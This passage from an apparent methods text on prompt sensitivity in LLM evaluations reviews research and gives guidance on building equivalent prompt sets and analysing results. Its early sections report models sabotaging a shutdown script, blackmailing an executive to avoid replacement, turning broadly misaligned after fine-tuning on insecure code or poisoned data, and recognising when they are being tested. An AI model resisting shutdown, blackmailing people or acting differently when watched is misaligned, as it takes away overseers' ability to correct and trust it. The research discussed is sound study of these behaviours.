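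Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The article quotes a prompt with the same priority clause but doesn't say whether the instructions were in the user prompt or the system prompt. Their placement could account for the discrepancy, since Palisade had already found more resistance with system-prompt instructions. A rate for "the clarified prompt" is hard to interpret without the prompt's full text and position.

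Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their environment and found them less effective than their own. According to Live Science, Palisade concluded that neither ambiguity nor a survival drive could be the whole explanation. It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior), which may teach models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions.

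### Whether a clarification changes the format or the treatment

A format change leaves the task the same. Palisade's second prompt is a format change because it makes the same request as the first in a different layout. The capitals in the third are a borderline case because they add urgency as well as changing the typography. The fourth prompt specifies which of two conflicting instructions takes priority. This changes what the model should do, so it is a treatment rather than a format change. The rise in Gemini's compliance from 7% to 100% is therefore mainly evidence that instructions about shutdown are effective, and weak evidence that the model is sensitive to format.

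Whether a change of wording counts as a different treatment also depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model disobeys a request to allow shutdown, each clear wording of the request is a version of the same treatment, and the claim should hold for all of them. By Thorstad's figures, Grok 4 disobeys with two wordings, but the disobedience almost disappears with the third. If the claim is that a model wants to survive, changing "yourself" to "the machine" is itself a treatment, because only "yourself" suggests that the model is at risk.

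The original finding partly holds. Several models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a task without being asked to, and some did so against a fairly clear instruction. But the experiments don't support the inference that the models have a survival drive, because a conflict between instructions explains most of the results, and the models complied when that conflict was removed.

A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that the clarified prompts prove less than they seem to. A model may work out that avoiding shutdown helps it reach its goal, but give more weight to an explicit order. Its obedience would then show only that the order was stronger, and developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut. The researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to complete an assigned task differs from valuing survival in general, and that the experiment gives no additional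 evidence that models value survival in general. They consider task-driven shutdown avoidance much easier to solve, because a developer can change the assigned goal.

The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because a weak preference for survival has no visible effect once compliance reaches 100%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild one may exist. The effect of Palisade's "never run again" warning also seems to depend on the rest of the prompt. A reader of Palisade's post rewrote the instructions as a scoring scheme, in which the model earned points for finishing the task, or for shutting down if a shutdown notice arrived. With this prompt, the warning made no appreciable difference. The reader took this as evidence against a survival instinct, though the scoring scheme might have outweighed one.

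Removing the conflict does not always eliminate self-preserving behavior. In an experiment by Anthropic (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), models learned from fictional emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Most of the models still blackmailed him when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same aims as they did. The full compliance in DeepMind's control experiment may therefore not extend beyond the math task.

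### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is the spread of bad behavior beyond a narrow task after fine-tuning (further training) on that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers here study the effect of training rather than of a prompt feature, but they still use prompts to measure it. In the standard test, the model answers eight open questions and a judge model scores the answers.

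The measured effect of training a model on insecure code depends heavily on the question asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. The gap in alignment scores was 32.1 points when the question asked for the model's wish, 29.9 points when it asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, and only 2.1 points when it came from a user who had had enough of her husband. Some variation is to be expected because these are different items, but it is large enough to change the overall result. The average gap over all eight questions is about 13 points, while a researcher who asked only the three with the smallest gaps would have found about 3.

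Wyse and colleagues (2025) interpreted emergent misalignment partly as prompt sensitivity. They found that asking models trained on insecure code to be evil reliably produced misaligned answers, while asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless often reduced such answers. The control models mostly lacked this sensitivity. A request to be evil changes the task, so this isn't sensitivity to format. The finding also doesn't undermine the original causal claim, because training on insecure code made the models this sensitive.

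*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard questions can also miss emergent misalignment. Earlier work had suggested that mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt. The system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a template for a Python string, which resembled the code in the training data.

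| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The figures are rates of misaligned answers, averaged over the questions and at least three training runs. The template changes the form of the answer but not the content requested, so by the usual definition it is a change of format. The rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code, so the template alone was not responsible. The effect of the training depended on the format, and a researcher who used only the standard format would have concluded that the training was almost harmless.

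Two further tests gave similar results. In the first, models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations passed the standard test but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code. In the second, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Changing the road trip to a fishing trip altered the test item itself, so this result shows a dependence on topic instead of format.

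These experiments show that a single well-chosen format is enough to overturn a claim that a behavior is absent. Dubiński and colleagues could choose that format because they knew what was in the training data. An outside evaluator without that knowledge would have to search for it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested changes with no obvious link to the training data. They appended one or a few random tokens to the eight questions in 200 ways, generated 30 responses to each version, and had a model rate how evil the responses were on a scale from 0 to 100. The spread in average ratings for a question ranged from 51.5 to 74.1 points, depending on the fine-tuned model.

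Some of that spread must be due to chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 30 responses has a standard error of about 5.5. The highest and lowest of 200 such averages would then lie about 30 points apart even if the added tokens did nothing. However, Li and colleagues could partly predict which versions would score higher from the original model's activations before fine-tuning. The correlations were between 0.53 and 0.75 for random tokens and between 0.33 and 0.42 for paraphrases. Averaging the ratings over groups of similar prompts probably made these correlations higher than they would be for individual prompts, but they still indicate that the variation is not all due to chance.

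Their explanation is that misbehavior spreads mainly to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, questions closer to the training data received more evil answers after fine-tuning (the average rank correlation with distance was −0.73, again on grouped prompts). This would account for the results with the Python template. It also responds to the view that prompt sensitivity explains away emergent misalignment, since the sensitivity would be a predictable consequence of what the model learned.

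Format can also mislead when it differs between sets of training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave, and then on safe advice. The misbehavior fell sharply after 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again. Much of the apparent recovery was therefore due to length.

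The basic finding that models trained on insecure code misbehave more than suitable controls has held up when both answer the same questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the judge classified 7.5% of the insecure-code models' answers as misaligned, against 0.2% for the secure-code models. A single misalignment rate is much harder to defend as a property of a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that such a rate captures the broad magnitude of the problem reasonably well but depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviors.

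### Questionnaires on personality, values and belief

Researchers also give models questionnaires designed for people and treat the answers as evidence of a personality or a political position. Röttger and colleagues (2024) challenged this practice in a study of the Political Compass Test, which asks how much the respondent agrees with political statements. They found that models expressed different views when forced to choose one of the listed answers, a restriction meant to make scoring possible, than when they could answer freely.

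In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of format with that of the trait a questionnaire is meant to measure, which the previous study did not do. They tested 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, telling each model to answer as one of five people. They also used five equivalent versions of each of four other parts of the prompt: the description of the person, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). They reworded the descriptions themselves and based the other versions on published research. The combinations give 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts for each item.

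For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities of the five possible ratings. They compared two prompts by their Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps that probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If F(k) and G(k) are the probabilities of a rating of k or lower with each prompt, the distance is

W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)| + |F(4) − G(4)|

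If a model always answers 3 with one prompt and splits its answers equally between 3 and 4 with another, the distance between the two sets of answers is half a step. On the Big Five Inventory, a common personality test, the average distance between prompts that described the same person in equivalent ways ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model.

Schwager and colleagues then divided the variation among the five parts of the prompt. Let P be the share that comes from which person the model plays, and A the sum of the shares from the four parts that should not matter. The artifact share is

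A / (A + P)

For most models, it exceeded 50% on most items. It tended to be lower in larger models, but it still exceeded 50% on some items at 14 billion parameters. Changing the task instruction or the answer symbols generally had more influence than rewording the item or the description of the person.

The artifact share can exceed 50% even when each artifact matters less than the person, because A adds up four components and P is only one. If the four artifacts explained 6%, 9%, 2% and 3% of the variation and the person explained 10%, the artifact share would be 67%. The share also depends on which people were chosen, and five with more extreme personalities would have lowered it. Schwager and colleagues read the ratings from token probabilities, which can exaggerate format effects, and they acknowledge that sampled answers might give a different result.

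A high artifact share most weakens claims based on absolute scores, such as the claim that a model is highly extraverted. Comparisons between simulated people in the same format are safer because a format effect that is equal for everyone cancels out. Interactions would still distort these comparisons, however. The formula omits interactions, although Schwager and colleagues report that they account for much of the remaining variation.

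Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, asked whether questions about opinions are more sensitive to format than questions with a correct answer. They used three datasets of each kind and models from four families. For each item and type of prompt change, they measured consistency, the share of prompt variants that led to the most common answer. If seven of ten variants lead to "agree", consistency is 0.7.

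| Change | Questions with a correct answer | Opinion questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout and spacing | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

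Average consistency was 0.849 for questions with a correct answer and 0.787 for opinion questions. The option-order figures may understate consistency on opinion questions. When the options move, a model that keeps the same opinion must choose a different letter, so an analysis has to match answers by content. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer through these changes where one existed, but their method section describes no equivalent step for opinions. If they compared letters, stable opinions would look unstable. Excluding option order reduces the average gap from 6.2 points to 4.6, so the two kinds of question still differ without it.

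The remaining gap comes mostly from layout, labels and paraphrases. Changing a model's answer from wrong to right alters its score on a knowledge test, whereas changing it from "agree" to "disagree" can alter the political position a researcher attributes to the model. Kamal and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers treat an answer as a stable belief only if it stays the same when the prompt changes.

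### A test of alignment evaluations

A five-day project in July 2026 applied this kind of check to alignment evaluations. The researchers tested 14 models on honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the prompts in 26 ways, from adding typing errors to changing the tone and framing. They expected larger models to be less sensitive, and changes in tone or sentiment to have more effect than changes in layout.

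The results supported neither expectation. Most effects differed between models and evaluations, and many models scored so close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts that a change could move their scores in only one direction. On the sycophancy evaluation, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence for this effect was weaker on the other two evaluations.

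The test was too small to rule out substantial effects. It used only two original prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, with four runs of each variation. For a behavior that occurs half the time, a rate based on four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points, and combining both honesty prompts only reduces it to about 18. With so few runs, an inconsistent pattern is likely whether or not the models were sensitive to wording.

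One consistent effect was that presenting the prompt as hypothetical made the models more sycophantic. The effect was smaller in more capable models, although this trend came largely from a few weaker Llama models. The authors recognized the danger of picking one result out of so many comparisons, but earlier research had already found that hypothetical framing can bypass models' safeguards. It is doubtful that this is a format effect, because asking what a model would say in a hypothetical case is a somewhat different question, and a different answer might be reasonable.

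### Missing controls and early warnings

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. It criticizes studies of scheming for lacking hypotheses and control conditions, for weak theoretical motivation, and for exaggerated interpretations. The shutdown dispute shows why controls matter. Palisade's first experiment had no condition in which the model could both finish its task and comply, so it couldn't distinguish self-preservation from task completion as the cause of the resistance. When DeepMind added that condition, the resistance disappeared.

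People often reply that a harmful behavior under one realistic prompt is already a warning, whatever its cause. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, went further, arguing that companies don't want such behavior "even in contrived scenarios" and that the results show where current safety techniques fall short. This is a sound argument that the behavior is possible, but it doesn't support any claim about how often the behavior occurs or what drives it.

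Rajamanoharan and Nanda reject the survival explanation but accept part of the warning. Users can't foresee every conflict between their instructions, so an agent could do damage through a misunderstanding. They call this accident risk and distinguish it from the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. The two risks call for different precautions, because clearer instructions reduce accident risk, but a model pursuing its own aims might disobey instructions that conflict with them.

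Thorstad considers the evidence too weak to support the stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions threaten a catastrophe. Palisade's later paper tested a single task in which no serious harm was possible, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of 13 models. These are good reasons not to generalize from the math task, but the same sabotage could still be harmful in an agent that already has access to real files and scripts.

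## Building a set of equivalent prompts

The shutdown dispute shows how easily a reworded prompt can turn into a different task. To vary format alone, a researcher needs a set of prompts that look different but ask for the same thing. She can build one in five steps:

1. Name the prompt population that the conclusion is about.
2. Choose which features to vary and which to hold fixed.
3. Generate the variants.
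4. Check that they keep the meaning.
5. Freeze the set before looking at any results.

The order matters because someone who picks prompts after seeing results may, without noticing, keep the ones that suit her hypothesis.

### Naming the prompt population

To support a claim about how a model behaves in use, an experiment needs prompts like those its users write, and real messages are the best source. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method for building evaluations with experts. The method takes prompts from places where people ask about a topic and leaves their wording almost unchanged. It adds expert-written and synthetic prompts because real messages rarely cover unusual or dangerous cases. An average over this mixture is an average over users only if the analysis weights each kind of prompt by its share of real use.

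Privacy often keeps researchers from getting real messages. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) recommend specifying the users first and then turning linguistic research about them into explicit rewriting rules. Their framework, AUGMENT, has rules for changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style formal, and writing in African American English.

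To test whether another laboratory would have reached the same conclusion, the relevant population is the prompts that researchers would plausibly write. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) sampled this population by collecting task instructions that language-technology researchers had written by hand. Models did considerably worse with these instructions than with those from their training.

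The widest population is every prompt that keeps the task the same. Nobody knows how often each of these prompts occurs, so an average over them has no obvious meaning, but they are useful for testing whether a result is stable. *Position* (2025), a paper on what benchmarks can reveal about capability, suggests comparing a model's performance on the original phrasing of each question with its average over many phrasings. A large gap means that the original phrasing was unrepresentative. The baseline prompt seems to have been unrepresentative for Mistral Large 4 in *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel models' creations are. The model scored 5.16 with the baseline prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases.

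### Choosing what to vary

It helps to divide the prompt into parts and decide whether to vary each one. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) uses four parts: the instruction, the layout and labels, the few-shot examples, and the text of the item. Features that differ across the prompt population should also vary in the experiment. Whatever stays fixed limits the claim, so an experiment that always uses the same few-shot examples supports a conclusion only about prompts with those examples.

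Varying one feature at a time shows which one is responsible for a change. To isolate the effect of wording, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded questions but kept the answers in their original order. Varying several features together covers more of the population of equivalent prompts. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) combined four option orders, three phrasings of the question and three places for the description of a simulated person into 36 formats, and used one at random for each call to the model. It did this to make simulated people's answers less uniform, but the same design suits a prompt experiment.

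The treatment needs separate handling. If a model rewrites the treated and untreated prompts independently, the two versions will differ in more than the treatment. It is safer to vary the shared text once and leave a slot for the treatment:

```
{instruction}

Question: Which gas makes up most of the air?
{treatment sentence, or nothing}
{options}
Answer:
```

Every format then appears once with the sentence about oxygen and once without it. The researcher can list different wordings of the treatment separately and combine them with the formats.

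### Balancing the order of options

Four answer options have 24 possible orders. An experiment doesn't need all of them to stop one option from benefiting from its position, because four rotations put each option in each position once. Adding neon to the question about the air gives these:

| Position | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 | Rotation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Argon | Neon |
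| B | Nitrogen | Argon | Neon | Oxygen |
| C | Argon | Neon | Oxygen | Nitrogen |
| D | Neon | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Argon |

Suppose a model picks the first option in 12% of runs, whatever that option is. If oxygen, the user's suggested answer, always comes first, all of those runs count as agreement with the user. Across the four rotations, they are divided evenly among the gases, at 3 percentage points each. Treated and untreated prompts should both use every rotation equally often, and answers have to be scored by the gas chosen rather than its letter.

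Rotation leaves some regularities in place. Nitrogen comes directly after oxygen in three of the four rotations, and oxygen never comes directly after nitrogen. Another set of four orders avoids this:

- oxygen, nitrogen, neon, argon
- nitrogen, argon, oxygen, neon
- argon, neon, nitrogen, oxygen
- neon, oxygen, argon, nitrogen

Each gas still appears once in each position, and now it also directly follows each of the others once. Neither set separates the effect of position from that of the letter. Separating them requires relabeling, which doubles the number of prompts if the researcher uses two labelings.

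Some options have a natural order. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end, and a shuffled rating scale is harder to read than one that runs from low to high. For a scale, researchers can usually call only the ascending and descending orders equivalent without dispute.

### Ways of generating variants

A grammar of formats like the one Sclar and colleagues wrote produces thousands of layouts with almost no effort and little risk of changing the meaning. It never changes the wording, so the prompts don't vary in phrasing, tone or most of what distinguishes one user's message from another's.

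A language model can reword prompts on a large scale. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* used one to paraphrase 53,966 benchmark questions. The model refused to rewrite 31 of them, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered its safeguards. Losing 31 questions is negligible for a knowledge test, but in a study of harmful requests, the refused items could be the ones that matter most.

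A subtler problem is that the rewrites may all sound alike. That can make items easier, and Romanou and colleagues add that models may prefer text written by models. Either effect would hide sensitivity to human wording. But rewriting doesn't always make items easier. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B reword science questions, and both that model and Mistral-7B answered the new versions less accurately. He suggests that the models had partly memorized the original questions, though Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and may also have garbled some of them.

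Generating paraphrases with several models gives some protection against results that depend on one model's style. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) analyzed Claude's paraphrases, then repeated the analysis with paraphrases by Gemini and GPT-5 and found the same pattern. This makes Claude's style an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out habits that all three models share.

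More specific paraphrasing instructions make it clearer what changed. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) handles synonym changes and syntactic changes separately. For syntax, the procedure selects one transformation, such as active to passive, and gives a model the relevant parts of the sentence and a template for making the change. However, the resulting set contains only the kinds of variation on the researcher's list.

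People can write variants that are both natural and tightly controlled. *AlienBench* uses five paraphrases written by hand, which avoid words such as "extraterrestrial", which suggests that the answer should be strange, and "animal", which narrows the range of acceptable answers. For *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts by hand to change one grammatical feature at a time. But writing by hand is slow, and a set written by two or three people reflects their habits.

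Modular tools combine these methods. With *PromptSuite*, the user supplies a template and chooses changes for each part. Three paraphrases of the instruction and three layouts give nine prompts per item, and the tool can draw combinations at random when there are too many to run. In its standard form, the tool paraphrases only the instruction. It can also add text on the same topic as the item, which is risky in a causal experiment because the new text may interact with the treatment.

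*NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a framework for generating training data, pairs each answer format with its own pattern for extracting the answer. This is worth copying because it prevents many scoring errors that can be mistaken for format effects.

### When two prompts mean the same

Every method except a strict grammar can change a prompt's meaning, so the researcher needs a rule for what counts as a change. Romanou and colleagues call a variant equivalent if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. Their rule works for test questions but doesn't apply directly to a disposition, which has no correct answer. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* requires sentences to be true in the same circumstances. This test suits statements better than instructions, which are neither true nor false.

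A more general working test is whether a competent reader should give the same answer to both prompts. Leidinger and colleagues treat versions of "Do you find this movie review positive?" with different modal verbs as equivalent. LLaMA 30B classified 86.0% of reviews correctly on average with "would" and 75.5% with "must". But "Must you find this movie review positive?" literally asks about an obligation, so a reader could reasonably answer no to a glowing review. "May" and "might" are much closer in meaning, yet OPT 30B scored 82.3% with one and 66.0% with the other. The gap between "may" and "might" is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to format.

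Near-synonyms can fail the test too. Two annotators checked 100 of *PromptSuite*'s paraphrases and found that 96% kept the meaning. In one of the failures, "sentiment" had become "emotional tone". A review that praises a heartbreaking film has a positive sentiment and a sad tone, so the two instructions call for different answers.

Two prompts can also have the same correct answer but differ in difficulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a model to imitate the way people type. One of its example questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A casual variant names both France and Paris, which removes two steps. Romanou and colleagues' rule would accept this variant because nothing necessary is missing. A test of ability therefore also needs a check that neither version gives more help than the other.

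Two prompts are equivalent if a reader should respond to both in the same way, whether or not a model does. If researchers accepted only prompts that led a model to the same response, they could never find that a model was sensitive to format. They should therefore keep a variant that passes this test even when they suspect that the model will draw information from its format.

Models can infer a lot from a small cue. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a request for a spreadsheet came from a benchmark or from real use. The request included a note that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive evidence of a benchmark, while GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical work. A neat multiple-choice layout might also suggest a test. The question calls for the same answer with or without that layout,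 so any resulting change in behavior is a format effect.

Whether two prompts are equivalent also depends on the outcome being measured. Writing "pls" doesn't change the correct answer to a question about gases, but a casual message may deserve a shorter or less formal reply, so an experiment that measures length or politeness can't treat "pls" as only a change in format. Similarly, dialect should make no difference to a factual answer, but it may be the experimental treatment in a study of how models respond to different speakers.

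Equivalence is hardest to judge when prompts differ in tone or hypothetical framing. "Please answer" and "I order you to answer" call for the same fact, but a frightened patient and a calm one may need different replies to the same medical question. Asking what a model would say about a poem if a friend had written it describes a different situation from sharing one's own poem. When competent readers disagree about whether a variant is equivalent, the researcher can put it in a separate group and analyze the results with and without that group.

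### Checking the variants

AUGMENT checks whether a rewrite follows its rule, keeps the meaning and sounds like something a person would write. Chataigner and colleagues had people judge 4,452 rewrites against these criteria and compared their verdicts with an automatic filter's. In the table, precision is the share of rewrites accepted by the filter that people also accepted. Recall is the share of rewrites accepted by people that the filter also accepted.

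| Kind of rewrite | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Prepositions | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| African American English | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Synonyms | 66.6% | 90.6% |
| Active or passive voice | 42.6% | 72.4% |

More than half of the voice changes that passed the filter were faulty. The models often left the voice unchanged, swapped in synonyms or deleted content. An experiment that relied on this filter could therefore mistake an effect of missing information for an effect of grammar. Researchers need to check a filter against human judgments for each kind of change.

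### A worked check from ProtectionBench

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtectionBench, a benchmark of scenes in which a person or animal is at little risk and an object is about to be damaged. In one, rain begins to fall on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolor, and the model must say which it would deal with first. Models often chose the dog. To find out whether this depended on the wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite all 285 prompts once.

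Under the instructions, Gemini had to keep the subject, object, setting, physical states, numbers and waiting time, and leave the two possible actions in their original order. It could not add hazards, conclusions about risk, moral rules or a third option. The ban on moral rules was important because, in another experiment, inserting into a model's reasoning a rule that living beings take priority raised the share of subject-first choices by 19 to 38 points.

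Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each rewrite with its original without seeing each other's verdicts. They judged whether the meaning was the same, whether all the constraints remained, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed, since a rewrite that changes almost nothing would make any model look robust. If either judge rejected a rewrite, it was removed, and rejected rewrites were not repaired. That left 262 prompts from all 34 families of scenes.

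The researchers read 50 of the 262 rewrites and found no change of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the full set could still contain about a dozen faulty rewrites (the upper 95% limit). Even an accepted rewrite can be debatable. In the watercolor example, "deal with first" became "attend to first", which some readers may think fits a dog slightly better than a painting.

Four models answered each rewritten prompt four times. The table shows how often they put the person or animal first.

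| Model | Original | Rewritten | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% | 11.74% | −2.96 (−6.30 to 0.28) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% | 19.47% | 2.10 (−4.82 to 9.06) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% | 15.65% | −1.05 (−5.64 to 3.78) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% | 73.00% | −5.63 (−22.27 to 9.78) |

All the intervals include zero, so the check found no reliable shift. Li, Chen and colleagues claim robustness only to the rewrites they tested. Even that claim is weak for Jev, because its interval includes a fall of 22 points. DeepSeek's rate fell by a fifth, and its interval barely includes zero.

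This check left out five of the main study's nine models, including the three whose choices varied most between runs (MiniMax M3, Qwen3.5-27B and dots3-note-prev). A change of wording seems most likely to change the choices of those three. The check also can't detect a preference for whichever action comes first, because the rewrites kept the actions in the same order. In the paper's printed examples with two listed actions, the action for the animal comes first.

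The scoring changed along with the wording. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled the free-text answers to the rewritten prompts, while two other models had labeled the original answers, with further review where they disagreed. The change probably made little difference, since those two models agreed on more than 99% of the answers from the commercial systems, but scoring the old and new answers together would have removed the doubt.

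### What happens to rejected rewrites

The check removed 23 prompts, or 8%. Each remaining rewrite was still paired with its original, so the originals and rewrites stayed balanced. But the result covers only prompts that Gemini could rewrite acceptably. Prompts with many precise conditions may fail the check more often, and they may also be the ones where wording matters most.

A researcher can partly test for this by comparing the models' answers to all the original prompts with their answers to the original prompts that remained after the exclusions. DeepSeek put the subject first in 14.1% of its answers to all 285 prompts and in 14.7% of its answers to the 262 that remained. For the other three models, the difference was half a percentage point or less. The exclusions therefore hardly changed these rates for the original wording, but nobody knows how the models would have answered good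 rewrites of the 23 excluded prompts.

Chataigner and colleagues keep the original sentence when no rewrite passes. This preserves every item but makes the model look less sensitive. If a fifth of the "rewritten" prompts are really originals, and the others lower accuracy by 10 points, the measured drop is only 8. Reporting how many items kept their original wording would let readers correct for this.

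In a causal experiment, researchers have to remove a rewrite from both conditions if it fails in either. Otherwise the treated and untreated prompts would contain different items or formats.

### Freezing the set

Before the first real run, the researcher saves the final prompts, the rules for excluding them and the random seed for any sampling. She can test the rewriting instructions on separate items before then. Li, Chen and colleagues fixed their families of scenes before evaluating any model and never used model responses to select them.

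An evaluation that runs for years needs prompts that stay stable but don't become outdated. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* aims to keep 65% of its prompts the same between cycles and refreshes the rest as the field changes. The core set is locked before each run and doesn't change in response to how models perform. If a frozen prompt turns out to contain a mistake, the researcher should remove it from every condition and report the results with and without it.

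### One set for all models or one for each

Giving every model the same prompts can make a comparison unfair, because a prompt may suit one model better than another. Leidinger and colleagues found that prompts transferred poorly between models, and they criticize benchmarks that use a single fixed prompt for all models.

*EvalDetectBench* gives a reason for choosing prompts separately. It measures how well models can tell test conversations from real ones. A model reads a conversation and answers several yes-or-no or either-or questions about it, and the conversation's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The model is then evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, which would be 0.5 if the model guessed.

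Needham and colleagues (2025) selected five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them with every model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues instead wrote or adapted 20 questions and set aside a fifth of the conversations for calibration. For each model, they tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions and kept the one with the highest AUROC. In a smaller validation study, they checked the chosen questions on conversations they had not used to choose them.

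Selecting questions for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with the fixed set, but three of the six models gained nothing. No question was selected for every model. One was selected for five models but was no better than chance for GPT-5.4. With the fixed set, a model could therefore appear less able to recognize tests merely because the questions didn't suit it.

The objection is that the models are no longer measured the same way. A difference between their scores could come from the selected questions. Picking the best of thousands of combinations also inflates the score by chance, unless the final score is computed on new data. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues reduce the first problem by giving every model the same 20 candidates and the same selection procedure.

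Their questions also differ in meaning. One asks whether a conversation came from a benchmark, while another asks whether its likely purpose was to accomplish a practical task. When asked the first question about conversations from a coding benchmark, GPT-5.4 nearly always recognized the benchmark, but when asked the second, it classified their purpose as practical. Both answers are defensible, so the results are strong evidence that different questions suit different models, but weaker evidence that each model needs its own wording of the same question.

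The claim being tested should determine whether each model gets separate prompts or all models share a common set. Separate prompts are reasonable for measuring what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit an ability, because a common set may underestimate it. A common set is better for studying how models behave with ordinary users, who don't search thousands of prompt variations before they write.

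When a researcher is estimating a treatment effect, using the same set of prompts for every model also prevents her from giving each model the prompts that produce the largest effect. If some models can't follow the common format at all, she can choose a format that works for each by testing untreated prompts on separate items, and then keep it fixed.

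## Designing and analysing an experiment with many prompts

After finalising her set of prompts, the researcher has to decide how many formats to run, how to divide the items among them and how to calculate a margin of error. Researchers usually run hundreds of items in one format and calculate the margin from the variation between items. That margin can be far too narrow for a claim about other formats, as the invented example with three formats showed.

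### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark (1973) named this problem the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. A second experimenter picks other words at random and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs. Each could repeat the result with new people and the same words, yet both are wrong about nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people would not have helped, because the words would have stayed the same.

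Statisticians treat words as fixed if the conclusion covers only those words, and as random if they represent a larger population of words. Both experimenters treated the words as fixed but drew a conclusion about the population. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) analyzed the same mistake for stimuli of every kind in social psychology, where they considered it pervasive and largely ignored. In a prompt experiment, formats correspond to the words and items to the people, so testing 500 items in one wording supports a claim about that wording only.

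Ball and colleagues showed how large the error can be by asking GPT-4 how often a word such as "mango" appears in a list made up of two words, each repeated. One wording put the question before the list, and the other put it after. They tested each wording on 500 random lists of each length.

| List length | Correct, question first | Correct, list first |
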